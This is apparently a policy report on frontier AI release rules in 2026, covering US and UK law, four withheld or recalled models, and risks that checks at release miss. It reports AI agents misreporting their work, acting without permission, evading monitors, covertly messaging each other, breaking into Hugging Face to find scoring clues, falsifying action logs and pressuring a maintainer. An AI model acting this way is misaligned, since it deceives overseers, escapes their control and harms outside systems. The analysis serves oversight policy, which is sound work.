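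Law firms give different accounts of when the 30 days fall. Crowell & Moring places them before public release. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* and Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* place them before the release to trusted partners, and Fenwick's piece adds that the public might therefore wait longer than 30 days. If the partners had the model for another month, the government would first see it about 60 days before the launch. According to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*, an unsigned draft had asked for 90 days for government review alone.

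The tests are secret, which keeps hostile governments from learning what the United States considers dangerous, but also means a company can't work out for itself whether its model is covered. The threshold concerns only cyberattacks, so a model that was poor at hacking but could guide a beginner through making a biological virus would fall outside the procedure.

Besides not authorising compulsory licensing, the order also doesn't authorise any "preclearance, or permitting" requirement, in the words that Taft quotes. The agencies had until 1 August to design the framework for this cooperation, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). They can't use this order to make developers take part or to stop a model that does badly. The order relies partly on criminal law instead, and directs the Attorney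 General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

Developers may still feel some pressure to cooperate. Fenwick points out that the federal government is a major customer for many of them. That gives officials influence over companies that want government contracts, but much less over a developer that has no such contracts or publishes its weights. Informal pressure is also harder to challenge than a formal refusal, because a company that loses a contract gets no written decision on its model to take to court.

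### What Britain lacks

The United Kingdom has one of the world's most capable government testing bodies, but no law requires developers to work with it. On 18 November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party committee of MPs, published *Guardrails for growth*, which identifies ten gaps in the country's rules. The table lists each gap beside the closest provision in law elsewhere.

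| Gap in UK law | Closest rule elsewhere |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms and risks | China has numerical limits, mainly for content |
| No legal power to get access to models | The European Commission can evaluate models |
| No independent check of safety claims | Illinois requires audits from 2028 |
| Too little control of internal use, training and containment | US state laws require regular summaries of risks from internal use |
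| No safety evidence required before release | The EU requires tests |
| No compulsory reporting of incidents | California allows 15 days, New York and Illinois 72 hours |
| No power to restrict or halt a release | The EU and China have such powers |
| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | US state laws treat published weights like any other release |
| Inadequate liability and compensation | New EU product liability rules, due to apply from 9 December 2026, cover software |
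| Too little protection for whistleblowers | California protects staff who work on critical safety risks |

No country has filled all ten gaps. The first is that no law in the table sets a limit on catastrophic risk, so even a regulator with the power to stop a release would have to decide case by case how much danger is too much. The gap on irreversible releases is nearly as wide. The American state laws require the same report whether a developer publishes a model's weights or offers the model as a service, though it would make sense to require more evidence before publishing weights, which cannot be undone.

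The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argues that the government, accountable to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts. It calls the AI Security Institute's work invaluable but warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. The second problem is more serious, because the institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system in its published tests, and each time the company alone decided what to do about the release.

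British legislation would have limited reach, because American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models. Parliament could forbid a company to sell an unsafe model in Britain, but the company might choose not to sell there, and people in Britain could still download published weights. The committee recommends several approaches at once, including a legal duty on developers to prevent harm and an international convention. It has asked for evidence on how Britain could use its presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, to secure such a convention in 2027.

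### California's next step

Newsom's advisory panel made its recommendations on auditors and emergency shutdowns the same day the British report appeared. Licensing auditors would strengthen verification under SB 53. If the state rather than the company chose the auditor, licensing would also fix a weakness in the Illinois law.

The shutdown power would be the first in any of the three state laws to let an official stop a model. It would still be narrower than the ban in SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing unreasonably risky models. Under the panel's proposal, the state would step in only after a model had been released, a danger had emerged and the company had failed to deal with it. California could combine the two approaches by letting officials delay a release when an auditor finds that the developer hasn't followed its own framework. A delay would enforce the framework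 more strongly than a $1 million fine, and officials could check compliance without having to agree on how dangerous the model is.

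## What happened when releases were restricted, suspended or cancelled in 2026?

American companies restricted, slowed, suspended or cancelled the release of four frontier AI models in 2026. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. It launched Claude Fable 5 for everyone, but three days later the US government used a power meant for foreign trade to force the company to switch it off. OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra while it strengthened the safeguards, then cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. No American law gives officials a general power to refuse the release of an AI model, and the companies made the other three decisions themselves.

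### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because it was worried about how well the model could hack. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the company called the model "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting flaws in existing code. The model had also improved at much else, so Anthropic was holding back its best general product. Mythos Preview scored 97.6% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 42.3% for Claude Opus 4.6, according to WaveSpeedAI's *What Is Claude Mythos Preview*.

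InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) describes how Anthropic gave the model to a consortium called Project Glasswing in April. The members included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Amazon's cloud business also offered the model to approved organisations. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) explains that companies critical to the internet and open-source maintainers got access first so that they could strengthen their code. Anthropic published a 244-page system card, its first for a model it wasn't making commercially available.

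Anthropic seems to have limited the release of Mythos Preview on its own judgement. None of the four thresholds in its current policy is about how much a model helps a human hacker, so it could probably have released the model to everyone without breaking a published promise. No outside body was responsible for checking whether it should do so.

Anthropic then extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. The White House objected to wider access, but it had no licensing law to back this up, so any influence it had was informal.

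Anthropic never planned to release Mythos Preview to the general public. It built a second line of models, called Fable, with safeguards that block or weaken answers in risky areas. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that the latest Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Vetted organisations get Mythos and everyone else gets Fable. By mid-November, security teams and life scientists could apply for access through verification programmes. Anthropic kept Mythos users' data for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse. Seven months after the first Mythos model, the restriction was still in place, but it had become a rule about who may use the model with fewer safeguards.

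Anthropic's own test results show that this arrangement depends heavily on the safeguards. With its safeguards off, Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic sells to ordinary customers, scored 67.6% on CyScenarioBench, a hacking test, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1, which only vetted organisations could use. Opus 5.5 was also slightly ahead on a second security test. So by the autumn the public had a model that, without its safeguards, was at least as good at these tasks as one that Anthropic considered too risky for general use.

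### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic finished testing Fable 5, decided it was ready, and released it on 9 June with deliberately strict cybersecurity filters.

Three days later, on 12 June, the US government issued an export control directive ordering Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes Anthropic's account of the order. In response, Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers. Its other models stayed available.

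Outsiders can't tell what finding led to the order. Anthropic reported that the government's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. The reason may have been a weakness in Fable 5 that people reported after its launch. The government published no threshold with the order, so other developers couldn't check whether their own models were likely to receive a similar order.

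Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed the executive order that kept federal review voluntary. Yet when the government wanted a model off the market in June, it used trade law. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as an escalation in how the United States uses export controls.

Export controls are a poor fit for a safety problem. The directive allowed an American who wanted to attack a hospital's computers to keep using the model, while a Canadian engineer at Anthropic had to stop. It worked as a full recall only because Anthropic complied by shutting everyone out, presumably since it couldn't sort its customers by nationality in an evening. Greenberg Traurig advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that can sort users this way. If companies build them, a similar order might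 leave a flawed model in use across the United States.

Customers were without Fable 5 for roughly two weeks, until it returned about 18 days after its launch. Anthropic also restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations after the government approved. By mid-November, Anthropic had released two further versions of Fable, and the latest, Fable 5.2, was on general sale.

### GPT-6 Astra

Astra is the only one of the four for which a company had already published the relevant threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defined a Critical level of hacking ability and required the company to "halt further development" at that level until it had specified suitable safeguards and security controls. The company's leaders had the final say, as with any OpenAI release.

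On the night of 6 August OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached this level, and it announced this the next day. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. These included isolated test environments, stronger encryption of the model's weights, and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent, including during training. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability. (Anthropic had restricted who could use Mythos Preview, which is a little different.)

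OpenAI did not stop all work on Astra, as a strict reading of "halt further development" would seem to require. Its response is defensible if the new controls counted as the safeguards that the framework told it to specify. But the framework had set the threshold for stopping without settling which safeguards would allow work to continue, so OpenAI was writing those requirements when it already had to meet them. In April 2025 the company had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It was still rewriting the document in mid-August 2026, when it had a model that might already have reached that level, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

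It is also hard to tell how much of the delay the threshold caused. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the company's new caution to both the possible Critical rating and the July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI halted some training after that incident, and it would probably have slowed down in August even without a Preparedness Framework.

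By 1 September it had enough evidence to confirm the rating. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did far better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous leading model. During the test it also found and used two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI reported to the software's maintainers.

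On the same day, OpenAI declared Astra's safeguards good enough for release. In tests that tried to trick the models into helping with forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Further filters and monitoring backed up the model's own refusals. OpenAI also gave both models very hard or impossible hacking tasks, along with a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests when its usual safeguards were off, and Astra never did. Two days later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gave the rates as 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol and still zero for Astra. The company may have changed the test or the way it counted.

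Some of the evidence weighed against releasing Astra. It could evade its monitors when testers told it to, and OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put anything incriminating in its written reasoning. OpenAI took this seriously but did not treat it as a reason to wait. The framework required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which left the company's leaders to decide how much an unreliable monitor should count.

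The staged release began on 3 September. Organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme got Astra first, and paying ChatGPT users and developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI announced both stages at the same time, which suggests that it was following a schedule rather than waiting to see what the first group found. In 2019 it had left months between the stages of GPT-2's release. UK AISI found that Astra sometimes carried out supply-chain attacks nobody had asked for, but this finding came out on 28 September, when the public already had the model.

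OpenAI was more cautious about hacking. It at first reserved Astra's advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to more defenders through another programme, Daybreak Blue. Other users got a version with stricter filters. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that these filters might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. ChatGPT users might be able to review the action and continue, but tasks run through OpenAI's programming interface would end.

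On 29 September OpenAI added a section to Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. So within four weeks of Astra's release, people could use it in a new way that gave it more time to act with nobody watching.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal, says the model wrote better than GPT-6 Astra and could do more of a long task without help, but deceived people more often. In some tests it gave a false account of what it had and hadn't done. It also carried on with projects when it should have asked for permission, and tried to use outside tools where this might be unsafe.

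The two sets of results may be connected. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less "lazy", meaning less inclined to give up when a task got difficult. A model that has learned to keep going will finish more tasks, but it may also continue when a careful employee would stop and ask. OpenAI had to choose between a more persistent model and one that stayed within its instructions.

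On 28 September the company announced that it wouldn't release the model. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Jain said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and for telling users what it had done. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires protection against misaligned models that have dangerous abilities, but it contains no such bar and sets no limit on how often a model may misreport its work. OpenAI had recently introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it widely, so it may well have a specific pass mark internally. Outsiders don't know what the bar was, so they can't tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra narrowly missed it or failed badly.

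According to InfoCity, OpenAI kept the underlying model for further training and planned to study what had caused the problems. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company used the time to establish stronger safeguards. If GPT-6.1 had come out in October, customers would have had a new model 17 to 47 days before the improved Astra arrived.

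Customers eventually got a better and cheaper model after the GPT-6.1 generation was cancelled. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6.2 Astra」発表 表計算やスライドに強いシゴデキAI* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost per task, and that OpenAI cut its standard prices by 20%. The article also compares the price of the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol with that of GPT-6.1 Sol, so GPT-6.1 Sol apparently did go on sale despite the cancellation.

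The new model was riskier in at least one respect, since it was the first that OpenAI had released to the public with a High rating for self-improvement, the company's category for models that could speed up AI research. OpenAI also tightened its limits on hacking requests again, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) notes that the new limits may hinder legitimate security testing.

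### How the four cases compare

| Model | Rule behind the stop | Who decided | How long the public waited | Situation at the start of December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | No published threshold for hacking | Anthropic | About two months, until Fable 5 | Vetted organisations can use a successor, Mythos 5.2 |
| Fable 5 | Export controls, with no published safety test | US government | About two weeks | A successor, Fable 5.2, is on general sale |
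| GPT-6 Astra | A threshold published in advance | OpenAI | 27 days from the first warning to the first release | On general sale, with limits on hacking |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | A bar that OpenAI hasn't published | OpenAI | 17 to 47 days, until GPT-6.2 Astra | Never released |

The waiting times aren't quite comparable. OpenAI had announced no date for GPT-6 Astra before the August warning, so it may have needed some of the 27 days anyway. Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra were never released to the public, so their waiting times are measured to the release of a substitute.

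Only the Astra delay followed from a written threshold, and it is also the only one that an American state could have tried to enforce. If OpenAI had released Astra without the safeguards its framework required, California could have sued under SB 53, but only after the release and for at most $1 million. The European Commission could also have used its new powers, but only within the EU. Anthropic and OpenAI had made no comparable public promise about Mythos Preview's hacking or GPT-6.1 Astra's deception, so releasing either model would have been much harder to challenge under SB 53.

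Judging by the Fable order, the US government could probably have stopped any of these models, since they all have foreign users. That power differs from the one in the FRONTIER Act, under which the Secretary of Commerce would have to justify an order at a hearing. In the Fable case, Anthropic received a letter late on a Friday afternoon, and the government gave the public no finding to examine.

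The financial cost of these decisions is hard to estimate, and nobody appears to have published a figure for lost sales. Customers who had built Fable 5 into their work during its first three days had to switch to another model with almost no notice, which must have been expensive for some of them. OpenAI had postponed its stock market listing until 2027 and was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion in November, but Bloomberg doesn't attribute either to the cancelled release. The restrictions also affected people who defend computer systems. Those who weren't on Anthropic's approved list couldn't use Mythos Preview to find flaws in their systems, and filters sometimes block security researchers' legitimate work.

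The benefits are even harder to measure, because nobody knows which attacks would have happened without the restrictions. Glasswing is probably the clearest case, where defenders had about two months to look for flaws before Anthropic offered the public a model of the same class.

### Do voluntary requirements work?

On a favourable reading, voluntary release requirements worked in 2026. OpenAI had defined a danger level in writing years before any model came close to it. When one did, the company told the public within a day, restricted its own staff and added safeguards before launch. Seven weeks later it cancelled a product on the eve of its annual developer conference, commercially about the worst time to do so. Anthropic kept its best model from most paying customers, though no rule required it to. On that reading, a company that treated its safety policy as public relations would have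 acted differently in at least one of these cases.

A more sceptical reading is that requirements work only when the company, or the government of the day, wants them to. All three voluntary stops ended when the company that imposed them chose to end them. The stops also did the companies fairly little commercial harm. OpenAI's delays lasted weeks, and the cancelled model had a fault that customers would have disliked anyway, since few businesses want an agent that lies about what it has done. Anthropic worked with some of the world's largest technology companies while it kept Mythos Preview from everyone else. Safety and commercial interest roughly coincided each time, so these cases can't show what a company would do if the two conflicted.

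The favourable reading is also subject to selection bias. The public hears when a company holds back a model, but seldom when a company releases one that missed an internal standard. News coverage would have been the same whether companies had stopped three out of four such models or three out of thirty. To tell which, an outsider would need the test results and pass marks for the models that companies released.

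The government's behaviour fits the sceptical reading better. It suspended Fable 5 without publishing a reason, but issued no public order against Astra, although OpenAI had put Astra at the highest danger level in its own framework. Astra's safeguards may have been stronger, or officials may have seen more evidence before the launch, since OpenAI had promised to work with government agencies on testing. But without a published standard, outsiders cannot tell whether the government made a sound technical judgement or favoured one company over another.

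The sceptical reading explains more of the record, but it understates the written threshold's effect in Astra's case. Because OpenAI had defined Critical beforehand, its staff couldn't easily treat alarming results as just another improvement, and a quiet launch would have broken a public promise. The threshold made the company stop and disclose the danger, but it had much less influence on when the company started again, because the framework contained no test for that.

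None of these companies has yet had to hold back a model for long while a rival sold an equally dangerous one with weaker safeguards. OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its own requirements in that situation if it confirms what the rival has done, judges that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change publicly, and keeps its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI would make these judgements itself while it was losing customers.

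## Which risks does a check at release miss?

A check at release controls who outside the company can use a finished model. But some of the most serious accidents of 2026 happened during training and testing. OpenAI never planned to release the model most responsible for the worst of them, so no release requirement would have applied to it.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The first sign of trouble came two months before the break-in, while OpenAI was training several research models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left a note for other agents in a shared store of software packages on 12 May. In many of these training exercises, the agents weren't supposed to communicate or go online. On 26 May, an agent reached the internet by making the package store send requests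 for it.

An internal team noticed some of this in late May. But the people who dealt with an outage of the package store in early July didn't know that agents had been using it as a message board. They rebuilt the store, which happened to erase the messages. OpenAI's hacking tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat, and on 11 July they used previously unknown software flaws to run code on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

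Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimated that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be looking mainly for clues about how the test was scored. Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew, over 90% quickly joined in, although many recognised it was outside their task. A test that runs one isolated agent at a time could easily miss this kind of behaviour.

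The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, took no payment and read unredacted transcripts. But they had only six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove non-public information from their report. They also didn't examine the earlier incidents in training, so the account of May and June comes from OpenAI alone.

In these tests, the models had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products have. When OpenAI later added ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100. A release check on the finished product could therefore give a reassuring result for a model that had been dangerous in the laboratory.

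### Anthropic's tests and UK AISI's 122 runs

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which its models could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, models broke into the systems of three organisations. The earliest cases dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact hadn't noticed the break-ins.

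Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration at its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open, so they didn't have to break out. Claude Opus 4.7 got into a company's database containing several hundred rows of real data. Mythos 5 put a malicious package on a public software registry, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

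Anthropic considers this more an operational failure than an alignment failure. That seems fair for much of what happened, since the models had false information about where they were. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the company was real and still didn't stop. In two of those runs, however, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

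Such failures are also hard to find by sampling. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so someone who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding one.

UK AISI, by contrast, had deliberately switched on internet access. Between 25 and 28 July, according to AISI, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

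Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, but this shouldn't be read as a general failure rate, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained efforts. The runs also weren't independent, since later agents found and used public messages that another agent had left. For release rules, it matters more that AISI was testing Mythos 5 with its cyber filters off after Anthropic had already released it to selected organisations in June. Even after a model's release, versions with fewer safeguards stay in use in places the release check didn't cover.

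### Testing needs containment of its own

Testing for dangerous abilities means running a potentially dangerous model, usually with its filters off. A law that requires such tests should therefore also set security rules for them. The rules would have to cover outside evaluators, since one of these incidents involved a private testing partner and another a government institute.

AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each evaluation, and is adding monitoring that can block an action during a test. Its July alert came from general security monitoring, which detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The institute stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, but by then the behaviour had gone on for three days.

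Evaluators should also check that their tasks can be solved. At all three organisations, some agents acted outside their permitted limits after getting stuck. AISI had misconfigured some instructions, which made tasks appear impossible within the rules, but other agents broke the rules even when they had what they needed. OpenAI is now training its models to ask for help or stop when a task is broken or impossible. This training should help, but containment shouldn't depend on it.

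Monitoring can fail too. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate probably overstates how much warning staff would get in the next incident, because OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from this one. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified the record of some of their actions, always on a small scale, in about 7% of the evaluated transcripts. Evaluators therefore need logs that the agents can't alter.

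### Internal use, automated research and theft

During internal deployment, an employee's agent may have access to the company's code and research systems, so it could do damage that a customer's agent couldn't. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of the model's full sequence of actions, and then restored limited access.

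This case counts against relying on release tests, but it also shows a benefit of internal use. Staff found the problems before customers did, and a ban on internal use would have prevented that. A better rule would limit what the model can access inside the company at first, then widen that access as evidence accumulates.

The danger is greater when the internal work is AI research. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi describes a September paper whose authors included senior people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They warned that AI systems might soon automate AI research and that people could lose control of the result. They also urged the government to find out quickly what was happening inside the companies.

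Suppose a company uses a new model internally for six months before releasing it, and the model doubles the speed of its research. By the time of the release check, the company has made a year's worth of progress, and the next model may already be in training. The first model could have introduced hidden flaws into the next one's training data or tests before any customer used either model, and refusing to release the first would not remove those flaws.

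Theft is a risk for as long as the weights exist. CFG's *Why we should regulate AI before development* points out that a thief could steal a dangerous model that a company built by accident or for safety research and decided not to release. A thief who has the weights also gets around the company's filters and account checks. In 2023, the weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked online after the company shared them with approved researchers.

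In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) cites a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. At the time, no company had reached level three, which would probably stop criminal groups and dishonest employees. Security has improved since, but on 19 July, OpenAI's own agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters and reached secret credentials for its cloud systems. Developers now also have to protect weights from the models they are testing, not only from outside thieves.

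### New tools, new training and foreign models

A model can also become more dangerous after it passes a release check. CFG cites experiments in which researchers removed a model's safeguards by training it on a few harmful examples, in one case for about $200. New tools can also increase the danger by letting a model do things it could previously only advise on. CFG's examples are from older systems, but OpenAI added always-on agents to GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks after its release. Future models that keep learning while people use them would be even harder to check at release, because there would be no fixed version to test.

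A developer that runs the model as a service can control most of these changes. It can refuse to let customers retrain the model, and it can repeat the tests before adding a tool. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can make those changes, and the developer usually won't know.

A single check at release therefore works worst for open-weight models. Reviewers would have to judge what people might do with the model over several years, with the help of tools that don't exist yet, and couldn't rely much on safeguards that users can remove. If reviewers discover after two months that they wrongly approved a hosted model, the developer can switch it off, but if the model is open-weight, they can only warn people.

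The check at release matters most for models whose weights will be published, because the developer can't withdraw them afterwards. As part of the check, evaluators should try to retrain the model for harmful tasks. The check also needs a wider safety margin than one on a hosted model. A developer could also offer the model as a service for several months before publishing the weights, which would give people time to find problems while the developer could still withdraw it.

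Such a standard would have drawbacks. Open weights let researchers study a model closely and let people run it without sending their data to a company. Some models that are safe enough to host would fail it. Blocking the release of a model's weights would also achieve little if an equally dangerous model were already available for download.

A national release requirement does little to stop people from downloading open-weight models developed abroad. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that Chinese developers are producing more of these models, which are easy to adopt and hard to control after release.

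Belfield proposes using the supply of advanced chips to extend the rules abroad. An international agency would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, and countries without certification couldn't import the chips. The plan might influence who trains the next model, but it can't recall one that people have already downloaded. Belfield acknowledges that the plan would be less persuasive if developers could train frontier models with much less computing power or spread the training across many places.

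### What earlier and later checks would require

The proposals differ in when the check takes place. The table shows whether each would have covered the research model that drove the attack on Hugging Face.

| Requirement | When it applies | Would it have covered that model? |
|---|---|---|
| Release check | Before outsiders get access | No, because OpenAI never planned to release it |
| Risk assessment before training | Before a large run starts | Yes, but before anyone had seen how the model behaved |
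| Safety case during training | Before a run continues | Yes, and the first signs had appeared by late May |
| Review before internal deployment | Before employees use the model for practical work | Probably not, because it was still in testing |
| Reports on internal use | Every three months, or on another agreed schedule | Possibly, but the attack came 60 days after the first sign |
| Recall | After release | No |

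Under Belfield's plan, companies would first have to notify the government of large training runs. Later they would submit a safety case for each run, covering the model's expected abilities, the company's security and its testing plans. Eventually each run might need regulators' approval, as rocket launches and some high-risk biology experiments do. A run wouldn't go ahead unless regulators were confident that the risk was low enough. CFG also wants governments to define some systems as too dangerous to build.

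On 28 September, the day it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI proposed a check during training. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper's guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. thezvi thought full implementation would be far better than current practice, but wasn't sure it would be enough.

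By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, and that it has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its test systems. These measures fix several of the faults behind the July incident, but OpenAI still writes the requirements and decides whether it has met them, with oversight from a committee of its foundation's board.

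*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a later proposal to apply shared rules to several companies. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate at each of a series of capability thresholds before going further. The first check would test how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to decide when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity is easy to measure during training, but it can't show by itself whether a model is dangerous. OpenAI also hasn't specified the threshold or what would count as passing.

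California's SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Summaries are due every three months by default, but a developer can set another reasonable schedule. The framework OpenAI wrote in May to comply with Californian and EU law covers its released models, but covers internal ones only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight.

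A company can report only what it has understood. The July agents got around OpenAI's controls, so a report might in principle have mentioned them, but the leaders who handled the early July outage didn't know about the message board. Quarterly summaries are more useful for showing officials how internal use is changing than for stopping an incident that develops in days.

The Commons committee lists the lack of controls on training and internal deployment, with "enforceable containment", among the gaps Britain needs to fill. Enforcement would be the main change from current practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all tightened their test environments voluntarily after their incidents, and each could loosen them again. A legal duty would let an inspector check the environment before anything went wrong.

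Recall would require developers to monitor how people use a released model, report serious incidents and be able to withdraw the model quickly. Anthropic showed in June that a developer can withdraw a hosted model quickly, when it switched off Fable 5 for every customer. Hospitals or utilities that depend on a model would need a backup, or officials might hesitate to order a recall. A recall also can't recover stolen weights or remove knowledge an attacker has already gained from the model.

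### The burden on research

The main objection to checks before training is that nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. Reviewers would have to judge a forecast, and many harmless experiments would wait for approval alongside the few dangerous ones. Belfield accepts that people often discover a model's abilities only after training or even after release. He would therefore use training compute, which developers know in advance, to decide which runs to review.

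He expects the burden to be small because only a few companies can afford such runs, they do them once or twice a year, and they already assess the risks as part of their planning. It is still mostly true that few companies can afford them, but "once or twice a year" looks out of date. OpenAI released three major models in about five months of 2026, and developers may put the same underlying model through several rounds of reinforcement learning.

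Monitoring is also expensive. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new system adds an estimated 20% to the computing used to run the models it monitors. At that rate, a company that spent $100 million on running models in training and tests would pay another $20 million to monitor them. OpenAI also had to rebuild many of its research environments and reported significant delays.

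Still, a developer can isolate a training run, protect the weights and monitor the agents without predicting what the model will learn, so uncertainty about the model's abilities is a poor reason to skip containment. The developer could make the detailed safety argument partway through the run, when evaluators have something to test. The check at the start would then be fairly light and delay a harmless experiment only a little.

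A badly designed rule could also delay safety research, which often needs the same models and computers as other work. When OpenAI moved its research to more secure systems, it gave priority to safety and alignment work. A regulator could also review safety projects first, as long as they met the same containment rules. An experiment that makes a model deceptive to study deception may need stricter containment than an ordinary training run.

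## Should release requirements replace a pause in development or accompany one?

A pause stops or slows training, whereas a release requirement can delay customers' access to a model while the developer keeps training the next one. In September 2026, Elon Musk predicted that research wouldn't slow down but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Two weeks later, OpenAI did roughly this with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it kept for further training but didn't release.

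A requirement that applies during training is closer to a pause, because a developer that fails it has to stop. Since 2023, people have disagreed mainly about whether developers should stop now or only after failing a test, and about what would let them start again.

### Requirements without a pause

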